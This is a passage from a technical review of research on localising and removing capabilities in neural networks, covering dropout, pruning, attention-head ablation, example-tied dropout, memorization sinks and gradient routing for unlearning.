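Neither n-cut nor Q tests whether a cluster has an identifiable function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) proposes two measures for this. Importance is how much the network's performance depends on the cluster, and coherence is how consistently the cluster's neurons respond to particular features of the input. A cluster of near-copies could score well on both, but a high Q alone doesn't show that it does.

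### Dropout and superposition

Copies take up space, which affects how many things a layer can represent. Researchers often describe a layer's activity in terms of features, such as the presence of a vertical edge or a word in French. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own pattern of activity across several neurons and the patterns overlap. This is called superposition, and it works as long as few features are active at once, because overlapping patterns interfere.

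Superposition makes removal harder, since deleting a neuron disturbs every feature whose pattern includes it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how dropout changes it. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of features, few of which are active at a time. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

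F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

The networks had between 16 and 128 hidden neurons and learned three small tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the effective number of features fell steadily, by up to half. It fell more sharply in the narrow networks than in the wide ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that copying each feature uses up neurons, leaving a small network without room for its less important features.

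Accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose, so some features may have been missing because the network failed to learn the task, rather than because copies of other features displaced them. Bereska and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

Their findings seem to conflict with earlier work by Marshall and Kirchner, who found that dropout makes neurons respond to several unrelated features. But neurons can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose four neurons represent three features, and dropout makes it worthwhile to keep two copies of each. The six copies have to fit on four neurons, so at least one neuron must carry more than one feature, even though there are fewer features than neurons.

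The post *Superposition and Dropout* reports a similar result for very small artificial models. Dropout generally reduced superposition, except when features differed in importance and were often active. The author's tentative explanation is that dropout requires some redundancy, and that interference grows disproportionately as redundancy increases.

Simple probabilities suggest why dropout would favour copies and disfavour overlapping patterns. If a feature occupies n neurons and the dropout rate is p, dropout removes all of them with probability pⁿ and leaves all of them in place with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With four neurons and a dropout rate of 0.2, a feature stored as four copies disappears on 0.16% of steps, whereas a feature that the network can recognise only by its exact pattern across the four neurons is damaged on 59%.

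This is a mixed result for removing features. A feature overlaps less with others because there is less superposition, but it also has more copies, so removing it requires finding and deleting more neurons.

### Copies of facts in a language model

The networks discussed so far were small and mostly classified images. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning looked for a related effect in language models. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models, which predict the next word and have 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. They found the models more capable when trained without dropout, and also tested how easily they could change facts in BERT.

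One editing method, MEND, uses a small additional network to convert the gradient for a corrected fact into a change in the model's weights. Its edits succeeded more often in the models trained without dropout. The other method, ReFT, leaves the weights unchanged and learns an adjustment to the model's internal signals. It worked equally well in the models trained with and without dropout.

Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store multiple independent copies of a fact. Editing the weights might then change only one copy, while adjusting the signals could act after the copies have been combined. This fits both results better than the simpler explanation that the models without dropout were easier to edit because they were better models, since ReFT should then have improved too.

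But the evidence is indirect, because Liu and colleagues didn't locate the copies or delete them one by one. They tested editing only on BERT and reported the success rates only in a graph. They identify the model as BERT-base in the main text but as BERT-Large, which is about three times the size, in the appendix. If the hypothesis is correct, ordinary dropout during pretraining would make it harder to remove a fact by changing a small set of weights.

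### Scattering within a layer and across layers

Copies of a function can be in one layer or spread across several. The difference matters for removal because deleting a layer deletes all the copies inside it. Whether dropout encourages copying within a layer or across layers depends on the size of the parts it switches off.

The two-unit model extends to two layers with 100 units each, joined by residual connections so that the output is the sum of all 200 contributions. With ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.5, the lowest possible loss is 1/101 if the network uses only one layer and 1/201 if it uses both. Spreading the function across both layers lowers the loss by only about 0.005, because a layer this wide already has enough units to average out the noise.

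Now suppose that dropout switches off each whole layer with probability 0.5. All the units in a layer disappear together, so copies within it give no protection. The calculation is the same as for two units, with each layer's total contribution in place of w₁ and w₂. Using only one layer gives a loss of 1/2, and dividing the work equally between the two gives 1/3, an improvement of 0.17. How a layer divides its own contribution among its units makes no difference. (Without rescaling, as in LayerDrop, the best contributions are 2/3 each instead of 1/3, and the losses are the same.)

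This suggests that ordinary dropout mainly produces backups within layers, while LayerDrop produces them across layers. The evidence on ordinary dropout is reasonable, at least in small networks. Lange and colleagues calculated similarity separately for each layer, although their method could also compare units in different layers, so the near-copies they found were in the same layer. Filan and colleagues' clusters can extend through several layers, but the n-cut depends on connections between neurons and doesn't show whether two neurons have the same function.

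The evidence for LayerDrop is weaker, because a network can also survive the loss of layers that contributed little. The model also predicts that layers with equal drop rates will become equally important, but Fan and colleagues found that the layers nearest the input and output still mattered most. Real layers are not interchangeable, since a layer near the end can't easily replace an early one in turning words into a usable internal signal.

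*The Hydra Effect* shows that other layers can back up a deleted layer even in models trained without dropout. To show that LayerDrop adds to this backup, researchers would need to train matched models with and without it, delete the same layer from each, and compare how much the other layers' contributions change.

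## Does tolerating deletion mean that a capability has been localised?

A network's tolerance for losing a component doesn't show that the component held a capability, and often suggests that it didn't. In the two-unit calculation, dropping only the second unit drove its weight to zero, so deleting it afterwards removed nothing. More generally, if deleting a component leaves the loss unchanged on all possible text, the model keeps every capability it had. The loss directly reflects the probability the model gives each word, so those probabilities are also unchanged.

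A component with a low removal cost is removal-robust, whatever its removal effect. The two measures can therefore combine in four ways, and *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of each. Bair, Xu and colleagues switched off some of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. In the table below, the forget set consists of simple calculations, on which the complete model scores 85.3%. The retain set consists of four general tests: HellaSwag, BoolQ, MMLU and the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, instead of changes in loss.

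| | Low removal effect | High removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low removal cost | five random heads: arithmetic +0.9, general −1.1 | five heads chosen for arithmetic: arithmetic −67.2, general −0.2 |
| High removal cost | one head in the first layer: arithmetic −2.6, general −13.2 | one head in the second layer: arithmetic −85.3, general −37.9 |

Only the five arithmetic heads together behave like a removal-selective component, although Bair and colleagues found them after training rather than designating them beforehand. On the general tests alone, these heads look no more useful than five random ones. A developer who pruned by those tests could delete most of the model's arithmetic ability without noticing.

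Deleting a component can have exactly zero effect on performance in one subject even when the component is essential to another. For example, if a neuron outputs zero on all English text and is active only on French, deleting it leaves every English prediction unchanged, however much it harms the French ones.

### What an average conceals

A retain set that includes a capability may still contain very little text that depends on it. If a capability matters for 1% of the data and the loss there rises by 1.0, the average loss rises by only 0.01, even though the model's probability for the right word on that text has typically fallen by a factor of 2.7. That rise in the average is no bigger than the change from fine-tuning Fan and colleagues' LayerDrop model after it lost half its layers, and that change seemed negligible.

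Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for hidden losses of this kind in image networks. They trained 30 unpruned 50-layer networks on ImageNet and 30 more at each of four pruning rates, gradually removing the smallest weights from the latter during training. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether pruning had changed accuracy on that class by a different amount than it changed overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks.

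| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant shift | Images with a changed majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by about 4 points but shifted the relative accuracy of 637 classes. Although some classes did better than average, the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain, so the damage fell on a small group of classes.

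Some of the changes found at low pruning rates may be due to chance. At the 5% significance threshold that Hooker and colleagues used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would show a shift by chance. Storing the weights at lower precision without pruning lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, but the majority answer still differed on 2,019 images. About 2,000 images may therefore be close calls that can flip between any two groups of networks. The counts at 70% and 90% pruning are well above these levels.

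The affected images were also hard for unpruned networks, which classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. The 85 people who examined a sample found that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of unaffected images. They also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, so some of the changed answers are not clear errors.

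In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on text, with 9,840 training runs of BERT and an older kind of language network. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing half of BERT's weights with the method that generally did the least harm changed the majority answer for 5% of the sentence pairs. Accuracy fell much further on the affected texts than on average, partly because the researchers had selected those texts for their changed answers. A more informative finding is that the affected texts tended to be longer and more complex, and many were among the examples with the most influence on training.

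In large language models, the damage from pruning also depends on the task. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "cliff-like" failure in question answering and a steadier decline in language modelling. An average score can therefore hide the loss of an ability, but the pruning in these experiments was not aimed at particular abilities.

### Finding a capability's neurons after training

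If ordinary training already puts a capability in a few components, a developer could find and delete them afterwards. This would avoid the need for methods that steer the capability into a chosen part during training. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried this with a method called selective pruning. They measured how active each neuron was on the forget set and on the retain set, and ranked the neurons by

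score = (average activity on forget data) / (average activity on retain data + ε),

where activity is the absolute value of the neuron's output and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activity of 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. A neuron with an activity of 2 on both scores about 1, so it stays in the network longer even though it is more active on code. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the top-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons, recalculated the scores in case backup neurons had taken over, and repeated the process.

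In the largest OPT model, which has 6.7 billion weights, deletion could reduce next-word accuracy by about 35% on code while reducing it by 5% on general text. When accuracy on code fell by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by about 20%. By another measure, perplexity on code rose 64-fold while perplexity on general text doubled, which in terms of loss is a removal effect of 4.2 and a removal cost of 0.7. The deletion was therefore selective, but it still seriously damaged general performance. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder than removing code while keeping ordinary text.

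Pochinkov and Schoots also compared models trained with and without dropout. The table gives the largest gap they found between accuracy lost on code and accuracy lost on general text, so a higher number means more selective removal.

| Model | Dropout rate in training | Pruning feed-forward neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 0.1 | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica, 1.3 billion | 0.1 | 52.4 | 41.7 |
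| RoBERTa, 355 million | 0.1 | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | none | 46.2 | 46.6 |

They had expected dropout to make capabilities harder to separate by creating redundancy, but feed-forward pruning was more selective in the three models trained with dropout. They suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. The comparison can't establish this, because no two of the models differ only in dropout. OPT uses a different activation function from the others, RoBERTa fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and Galactica lacks the bias terms that Pythia has. Their suggestion also doesn't explain why pruning attention neurons was most selective in Pythia, the model trained without dropout.

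Redundancy may matter less for selective pruning than Pochinkov and Schoots expected. If dropout produces near-copies of a neuron, as Lange and colleagues' results suggest, those copies should be active on the same texts and have similar scores, so selective pruning would tend to delete them together.

### Removing a few attention heads

Bair and colleagues searched for attention heads instead of neurons. They switched off random groups of heads, much as structured dropout does, but in a finished model and only to take measurements. This let them use only 100 to 200 evaluations of the model for the main tasks. The obvious method is to delete each head in turn, keep the most damaging deletion, and repeat until five heads are gone, which takes 5,120 evaluations in Llama 3.1 8B.

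For school mathematics, they used 100 masks that each switched off about 20 heads, so each head was missing from about two of them. They then fitted the equation

accuracy under mask i = b + Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ + error.

Here b is the accuracy with no heads missing, Φᵢⱼ is 1 if mask i switches off head j and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is the change in accuracy from losing head j. With 1,024 unknown values and 100 measurements, many solutions fit equally well. Bair and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the total size of the xⱼ, which sets most of them to zero. This technique, called compressed sensing, works if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

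The table shows the effect of removing the five heads chosen for each task from Llama 3.1 8B. The hazardous-knowledge scores come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Task | Complete model's score | Change on the task | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| producing swear words on request | 100.0 | −80.0 | −0.5 |
| school mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.5 | −40.6 | −1.0 |
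| rhyming | 65.5 | −18.3 | −2.7 |
| programming (MBPP) | 58.4 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| hazardous chemistry | 53.2 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| hazardous cybersecurity | 45.9 | −2.6 | −0.9 |
| hazardous biology | 72.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Swearing and mathematical ability collapsed, while hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The heads chosen for biology mattered less for the biology questions than for the general tests. This may mean that a model spreads factual knowledge more widely than skills, or stores it mainly outside the attention heads.

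The small changes on general tests also need careful interpretation. Bair and colleagues excluded "universal" heads, whose removal harms many tasks at once, before they chose the five heads for each task. The average can again hide uneven damage. Removing the programming heads from Qwen 2.5 7B lowered the general average by 3.7 points, but HellaSwag fell by 9.1 points and MMLU by only 0.6.

When Bair and colleagues kept the heads that mattered most for one task and switched off most of the others, the model did that task badly. Those heads are necessary for the task, but the capability also depends on the rest of the network.

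#### A head for multiple-choice questions

Deleting a single head from a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, appears at first to remove hazardous knowledge. The model's hazardous-biology score fell from 56.5% to 26.0%, almost exactly chance, while its scores on HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Challenge barely changed.

But the same deletion lowered the score on MMLU, which covers ordinary academic subjects, from 45.9% to 24.6%. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head is probably used to answer multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject. The model may still contain the biology knowledge but be unable to pick the right option. If the retain set had included only the other three tests, the head would have seemed removal-selective for biology.

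### Deletions that improve a score

Removing a component can also improve performance. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for heads whose removal makes a model better at a task. They tested every head alone on one set of examples, took the ten best candidates, and tried all 175 combinations of up to three. They then measured the best combination on new examples, which guards against picking heads that helped only by luck.

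Accuracy rose for all three models on all four tasks. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3, which has about 3 billion weights, went from 70.4% to 83.5%. The other gains ranged from 1.3 to 6.3 points. Some are too small to mean much alone, such as SmolLM3's 1.6-point gain in programming, which amounts to eight of 500 problems.

Nguyen and colleagues explain how successful training could produce such heads with a small attention model that learns two tasks. Both tasks have an input U, which is either 1 or −1. The right answer to task A doesn't depend on U, while the right answer to task B includes aU, where a is a fixed number. The model has to use the same coefficient w for U in both tasks, which gives squared errors of

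w² on task A and (a − w)² on task B.

The average error is lowest at w = a/2. If a = 2, then w = 1 and each task has an error of 1. Nguyen and colleagues proved that gradient descent from small starting weights puts the disputed input into particular heads. Removing that input's contribution sets w to 0, which lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 but raises the error on task B from 1 to 4, so the average error doubles.

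The results reported for real language models cover only the gains on the target task, so it is unknown whether the deletions harmed other tasks. An improvement in arithmetic after deleting three heads doesn't show that the heads were useless, because they may have contributed to something else.

### What a fair test of selectivity includes

A low score on the forget set means little if the model is broken. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned Llama 2 7B to make it less toxic, the first pruning step reduced the share of outputs above a toxicity threshold from 1.5% to zero, and MMLU fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After further pruning, perplexity exceeded 100,000 and MMLU fell to 0%, but the share of toxic outputs stayed at zero because the model was writing gibberish.

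A test should also delete a random component of equal size for comparison, since deleting anything may do some damage. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by 6 points on average, so not all of the 40.6-point fall from removing the mathematics heads was specific to those heads.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains the most careful version of this control. The researchers estimated how much deleting each weight would raise the loss on harmful answers, using the gradient term of the formula that Gomez and colleagues used. They then deleted the highest-ranked weights, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. The deleted weights made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers fell sharply, even when the researchers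 had disabled the model's ability to refuse.

For comparison, they deleted the same number of random weights from each matrix, with nearly the same distribution of magnitudes, because deleting large weights tends to do more damage than deleting small ones. Neither the random deletions nor deleting the next-ranked weights reproduced the effect. When Orgad and colleagues applied their method to factual knowledge, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities. This agrees with the weak results for hazardous knowledge in Bair and colleagues' experiments.

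The retain set should include harmless data that closely resemble the forget set, because removal is most likely to damage performance on such data. If hazardous virology has been removed from a model, these data would include ordinary medicine and biology. Orgad and colleagues found that their pruned models largely kept their scores on most general tests but refused more harmless requests for financial advice, which a test on unrelated text would have missed.

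Testing whether a capability has been removed also requires more than one forget measure. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models produced far fewer harmful answers but could still largely recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. This suited their aim of stopping harmful answers without erasing knowledge, but a developer who wanted the knowledge removed would consider it a failure.

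The choice of text can change the result in the same way. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning left the loss on unsafe requests nearly unchanged but raised the loss on the opening words of unsafe answers. The removal effect would therefore be clear on a forget set made of the answers but almost absent on one made of the requests.

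## Can dropout be tied to particular training data?

In LayerDrop and targeted dropout, the mask doesn't depend on the example the network is processing, so neither method can direct particular training data to a chosen part of the network. The obvious change is to let the example determine the mask, so that the same neurons are active every time that example appears.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues tried tying dropout to particular training data in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), a study of how image networks memorise. They changed 10% of the training labels to randomly chosen wrong classes, which a network can learn only by memorising the images.

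They first looked for where an ordinary network stores the wrong labels. They reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained only that layer, using only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels, so the other layers contained enough information to produce them. They then switched off neurons one by one until the network changed its answer to a given image. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The few neurons that mattered were scattered over many layers, which makes them inconvenient to delete.

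### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues therefore chose the place for memorised information in advance. Their method, example-tied dropout, works as follows:

1. In each layer, set aside a share p_gen of the neurons that are always active.
2. Give every training example a fixed random selection of the remaining neurons, of a size set by p_mem.
3. Whenever an example comes up in training, switch on the always-active neurons and that example's selection, and switch off the rest.
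4. After training, switch off all the neurons outside the always-active group.

In a layer of 100 neurons with p_gen = 0.4 and p_mem = 0.2, 40 neurons are always active. Each example also uses 12 of the other 60, because p_mem is a share of the remaining neurons. Each of those 60 is used by a fifth of all the examples, so no example has a neuron to itself. But there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 12 neurons from 60, so an example's combination is almost certainly unique.

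The table shows the percentage of images for which ResNet-9, a small residual network, predicted the label before and after step 4. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Data | Correct labels, before | After | Wrong labels, before | After | New images, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 90.8 | 99.3 | 3.1 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 0.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
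| SVHN | 99.9 | 95.8 | 99.6 | 1.4 | 89.5 | 89.6 |

The network now reproduced only 3.1% of the memorised labels. Random guessing would reproduce about 10%, so the network was usually recognising what the pictures really showed. Accuracy fell by nine points on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images but rose on new images. Maini and colleagues found that most of the correctly labelled images the network now got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset.

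The separation was not perfect. With p_mem = 0.2, raising p_gen from 0.1 to 0.6 enlarged the always-active group and increased accuracy on correctly labelled images from 86.9% to 95.0%, but the larger group also memorised more, and the share of wrong labels that survived removal rose from 2.8% to 6.9%.

For comparison, they trained one network with ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.4 and another with only 40% of its weights. These reproduced 99.5% and 99.8% of the wrong labels. So neither random masks nor a smaller network prevents memorisation. The comparison says less about removal, because neither baseline has a designated group of neurons to delete. (The paper lists the example-tied network in this comparison as having p_gen = 0.4 and p_mem = 0.2, but its figures match those given elsewhere for p_gen = 0.3.)

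### Memorised text in language models

Language models are a harder case because a memorised passage of ordinary prose, unlike a wrong label, is consistent with the rest of what the network learns. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on about 20,000 simple children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. They then tried two existing methods for finding the neurons responsible for memorisation after training. One learns a mask over the neurons, and the other, integrated gradients, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the prediction.

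Both methods had only partial success. Integrated gradients worked well when the repeated text contained strings of random tokens, but with natural stories it removed less of the memorised text and harmed the model's general performance more. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the model memorises natural text partly with the same mechanisms it uses for language. They also prove, for a simplified linear network and under several assumptions, that gradient descent doesn't reach a solution that stores the memorised text separately. In this setting, training ends at the solution with the smallest weights, and reusing general features takes smaller weights than storing the text separately.

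*Guess or Recall?* (2025) similarly describes memorised paragraphs as distributed over many triggers and entangled with general abilities. But it also cites work in which switching off attention blocks in the highest layers reduced memorisation while preserving performance, so searching after training can sometimes work.

Memorization Sinks applies example-tied dropout to the feed-forward layers of a transformer. Each text has an identification number, which the program uses to start a random number generator that produces the text's mask. The same text always gets the same mask, so the program doesn't need to store it. In the larger experiments, the identification number is a hash, a code computed from the text itself, so exact copies get the same mask.

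The first model had 344 million weights and 4,096 feed-forward neurons per layer. In each layer, all texts shared about 2,870 neurons. The other 1,230 or so were sink neurons, and each text activated 30% of them, or about 370. With the sink neurons removed, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. The ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. Removing the sink neurons raised the first model's loss on those stories to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. This is a large effect, but the shared neurons evidently still held some of the memorised text.

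Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on one and two billion tokens of mostly general text, in which only 5,000 children's stories were repeated. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Performance on new stories remained close to that of a model trained ordinarily with repetition. The separation raised loss on new text above that of an ordinary model of the same size, and the increase was larger for smaller models.

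### Why the mask has to be consistent

The method does not prevent the shared neurons from memorising, since they are active and receive gradients whenever a repeated text comes up. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the separation to interference between repetitions, when training on other texts partly erases what the shared neurons have just memorised. The sink neurons are inactive on most of those texts, so they retain more. Once they retain enough to predict the repeated text, its loss is low and its gradients are small, so the shared neurons relearn little of it.

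Suppose the network's output should be higher by 1 on one unusual example and unchanged on the others. A shared neuron is active on every example, and a private neuron is active only on the unusual one. Each time the unusual example appears, training increases each neuron's contribution by a quarter of the remaining error. Between appearances, training on the other examples halves the shared neuron's contribution but does not change the private neuron's.

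| Appearances of the example | Shared neuron | Private neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The shared neuron memorises at first and then loses what it learned. If both neurons were active on every example, their total would settle into swinging between 0.33 and 0.67, rising at each appearance and falling in between.

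Suppose a random mask switches off the second neuron on half of all steps. The neuron then avoids half of the interference but also misses half of the appearances of the unusual example. Its balance between learning and erasure is the same as the shared neuron's, so the memory is no more likely to collect there. A consistent mask changes that balance because it keeps the neuron active whenever the example appears and switches it off for most of the interference.

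Ghosal and colleagues observed both patterns in real training. They showed a model the same story every 40 steps. Late in training, the ordinary model's loss on the story still rose and fell sharply, while the sink model's loss stayed lower and steadier. In the main experiment, with the sinks removed, the loss on repeated stories began to rise again later in training, as expected if the shared neurons were losing memorised content.

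They also derived bounds for a simplified layer. Let a text appear k times in N training steps, and let a sink neuron be active on a share p of the other texts. The amount by which each group of neurons raises the score of the memorised next word is then

shared neurons: at most γ[k(1 − c_min) − (N − k)εc_min]

sink neurons: at least γ[k(1 − c_max) − p(N − k)εc_max].

Here γ is the step size, ε measures how similar the other texts' activity is to that of the memorised text, and c_min and c_max are the lowest and highest probabilities the model can give a word. The first term in each line is learning and the second is erasure, which is multiplied by p only for the sinks. (The paper defines ε as the smallest similarity to any other text. The second bound would need the largest, so it holds as written only if all the similarities are equal.)

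Two of their tests varied the protection directly. In one, activating 30% of the sink neurons on each text worked best, and the separation broke down at 70%. In the other, they gave some repetitions of a story the wrong identification number. The method still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had the wrong number, but it isolated the stories much less well at 50%. This is the best direct evidence that keeping the mask consistent matters, because the number of active neurons stayed the same throughout the second test.

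*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf et al., 2026) supports the account for text that an ordinary language model sees often. The study estimated how updates from other training data affect memorised passages in the Pythia models. For passages that occur more than five times in the training data, those updates worked against memorisation from early in training until the end. For memorised passages that occur five times or fewer, the average effect was around zero.

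This could be a problem for Memorization Sinks, because if other text doesn't erase a rare passage, the shared neurons may keep whatever they have learned of it. Eichin and colleagues used only 32 passages of each kind and simulated the updates at saved stages of training, so their result is only suggestive. But it is a reason to test Memorization Sinks on text that appears just a few times, not only on stories repeated many times.

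Interference may also explain why the image results are so much cleaner. Maini and colleagues found that while the network was memorising the wrong labels, the average gradients from mislabelled and correctly labelled images pointed in nearly opposite directions. Training on correctly labelled images therefore erases the wrong labels very effectively. Training on one children's story probably erases much less of another, since much of what helps predict the first also helps predict the second.

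### Minority groups

*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) uses example-tied dropout for a different purpose. Image classifiers often rely on a shortcut that works for most of the training data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men, so a network can predict hair colour well by labelling men as not blond, and can then memorise the few exceptions.

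In a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA, they found that switching off a few neurons could change the prediction for an image of a blond man, while images from other groups required switching off more. In about three-quarters of cases, switching off these few neurons improved accuracy on new images from the group with the lowest accuracy. They then trained a network with example-tied dropout after one of its later blocks. Accuracy on that group was about 45% with the memorising neurons active and about 80% with them switched off.

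A benchmark with five datasets gave smaller gains on CelebA. The table shows the accuracy on the worst-served group, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Smallest group's share of training data | Ordinary training | FairDropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 0.9% | 69.1 | 75.6 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 8.6% | 82.1 | 85.9 |
| Waterbirds (land birds and water birds) | 1.2% | 57.6 | 77.8 |
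| MultiNLI (relations between sentences) | 0.7% | 66.4 | 70.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 2.6% | 68.6 | 70.6 |

The ordinary CelebA network scores 69.1% here, compared with 45% in the first experiment, so better-tuned ordinary training may achieve much of that experiment's gain. Accuracy also depends heavily on the settings. With p_mem = 0.1, lowering p_gen from 0.5 to 0.2 raised CelebA accuracy from 56.14% to 71.66%. The benchmark doesn't include ordinary dropout or a network with a narrower layer, comparisons that would show how much of the improvement comes from tying the masks to examples.

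Deleting the neurons improved the network's ability to recognise blond men rather than removing it. The deleted neurons seem to have held information about individual photographs, and the shared neurons held whatever general ability the network had with this group. Nanfack and Belilovsky never gave the network group labels for the photographs, so the masks could not have gathered a group's examples in one set of neurons.

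### One mask for each source

A mask can also be assigned to a whole source, such as a website, an author or a topic. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, call models trained this way NULLs. They trained one with a billion weights on Wikipedia, treating each of Wikipedia's roughly six million articles as a source. Each feed-forward layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sink neurons, and each article activated 100 of the sinks. Two articles therefore have 1.25 sink neurons in common on average.

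Removing all the sinks would remove what the model had learned separately from every article, so the program normally picks the article most similar to the prompt and activates that article's sinks. To "unlearn" an article, it activates the sinks of the next most similar article instead. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on facts from the articles by comparing the probability of the right answer with that of plausible wrong ones. With an article's sinks off, the model could no longer predict most facts that appeared only in that article. Most of those it still predicted could also be predicted by a model trained without the article. The model could still predict facts that appeared in several articles, whereas two methods that fine-tune a finished model to forget an article damaged those shared facts at about the same rate as facts found only in the article.

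They also trained a model on general web text, divided into 5,000 topics, with the seven Harry Potter books as one more source. With the Harry Potter sinks turned off, the model matched one trained without the books, both in its loss on them and in how fast it relearned them. A conventionally unlearned model recovered its performance on the books within ten steps of fine-tuning. On four general tests, NULLs averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model of equal size averaged 55.5%. But both scored close to chance on Winogrande, one of the four, so these tests would not reveal a loss of more advanced abilities.

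In these experiments the sinks were inactive but still present. Anyone who downloaded the weights could switch the sinks back on, so an open-weight release would require deleting them. Ghosal and colleagues mention deletion but evaluate only switching the sinks off. Deleting the sinks for a few articles should do little harm, since each article uses about 1.25% of the pool. But if the masks are independent, deleting the sinks for 55 articles would remove half of the pool, including about half of every other article's sinks.

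Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, avoid this overlap in image classifiers by storing each example's information outside the network. Each training image has its own entry in an external memory, and the network receives both the image and its entry. Training randomly withholds one or the other so that the network doesn't rely too much on either. Deleting an entry then leaves the other entries unchanged. However, the memory grows with the training set, and Laguna and colleagues say the design encourages the separation but doesn't formally guarantee it.

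### From examples to capabilities

These methods separate what is particular to an example or source from what many of them have in common. A dangerous capability consists mostly of what they have in common. If a thousand virology documents each had their own mask, the sinks would collect each document's peculiarities, such as exact wording or a result that no other document reports, while the principles that recur across the documents would build up in the shared neurons. Deleting every sink would then leave the loss on new virology texts nearly unchanged, so the removal effect would be close to zero. Preserving shared facts is desirable when removing one article to honour a copyright claim, but it would defeat the purpose of removing a dangerous capability.

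A developer could instead give all the virology documents the same mask, much as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. The developer would have to decide before training which documents belong together, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle removal requests that don't match those groups. The method also relies on the rest of the training data to erase virology from the shared neurons. Text about football might erase it, but text about ordinary cell biology would probably reinforce much of it. Gradient routing doesn't depend on this erasure, because it can block the updates that would teach the shared neurons virology.

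## How does gradient routing place a capability in a removable part?

Gradient routing lets the whole network compute each prediction but controls which parts learn from it. In ordinary training, a text about viruses can update every weight that contributed to the prediction. Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the method, choose a group of neurons before training, confine the updates from certain texts to that group, and delete the group after training.

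### The routed derivative

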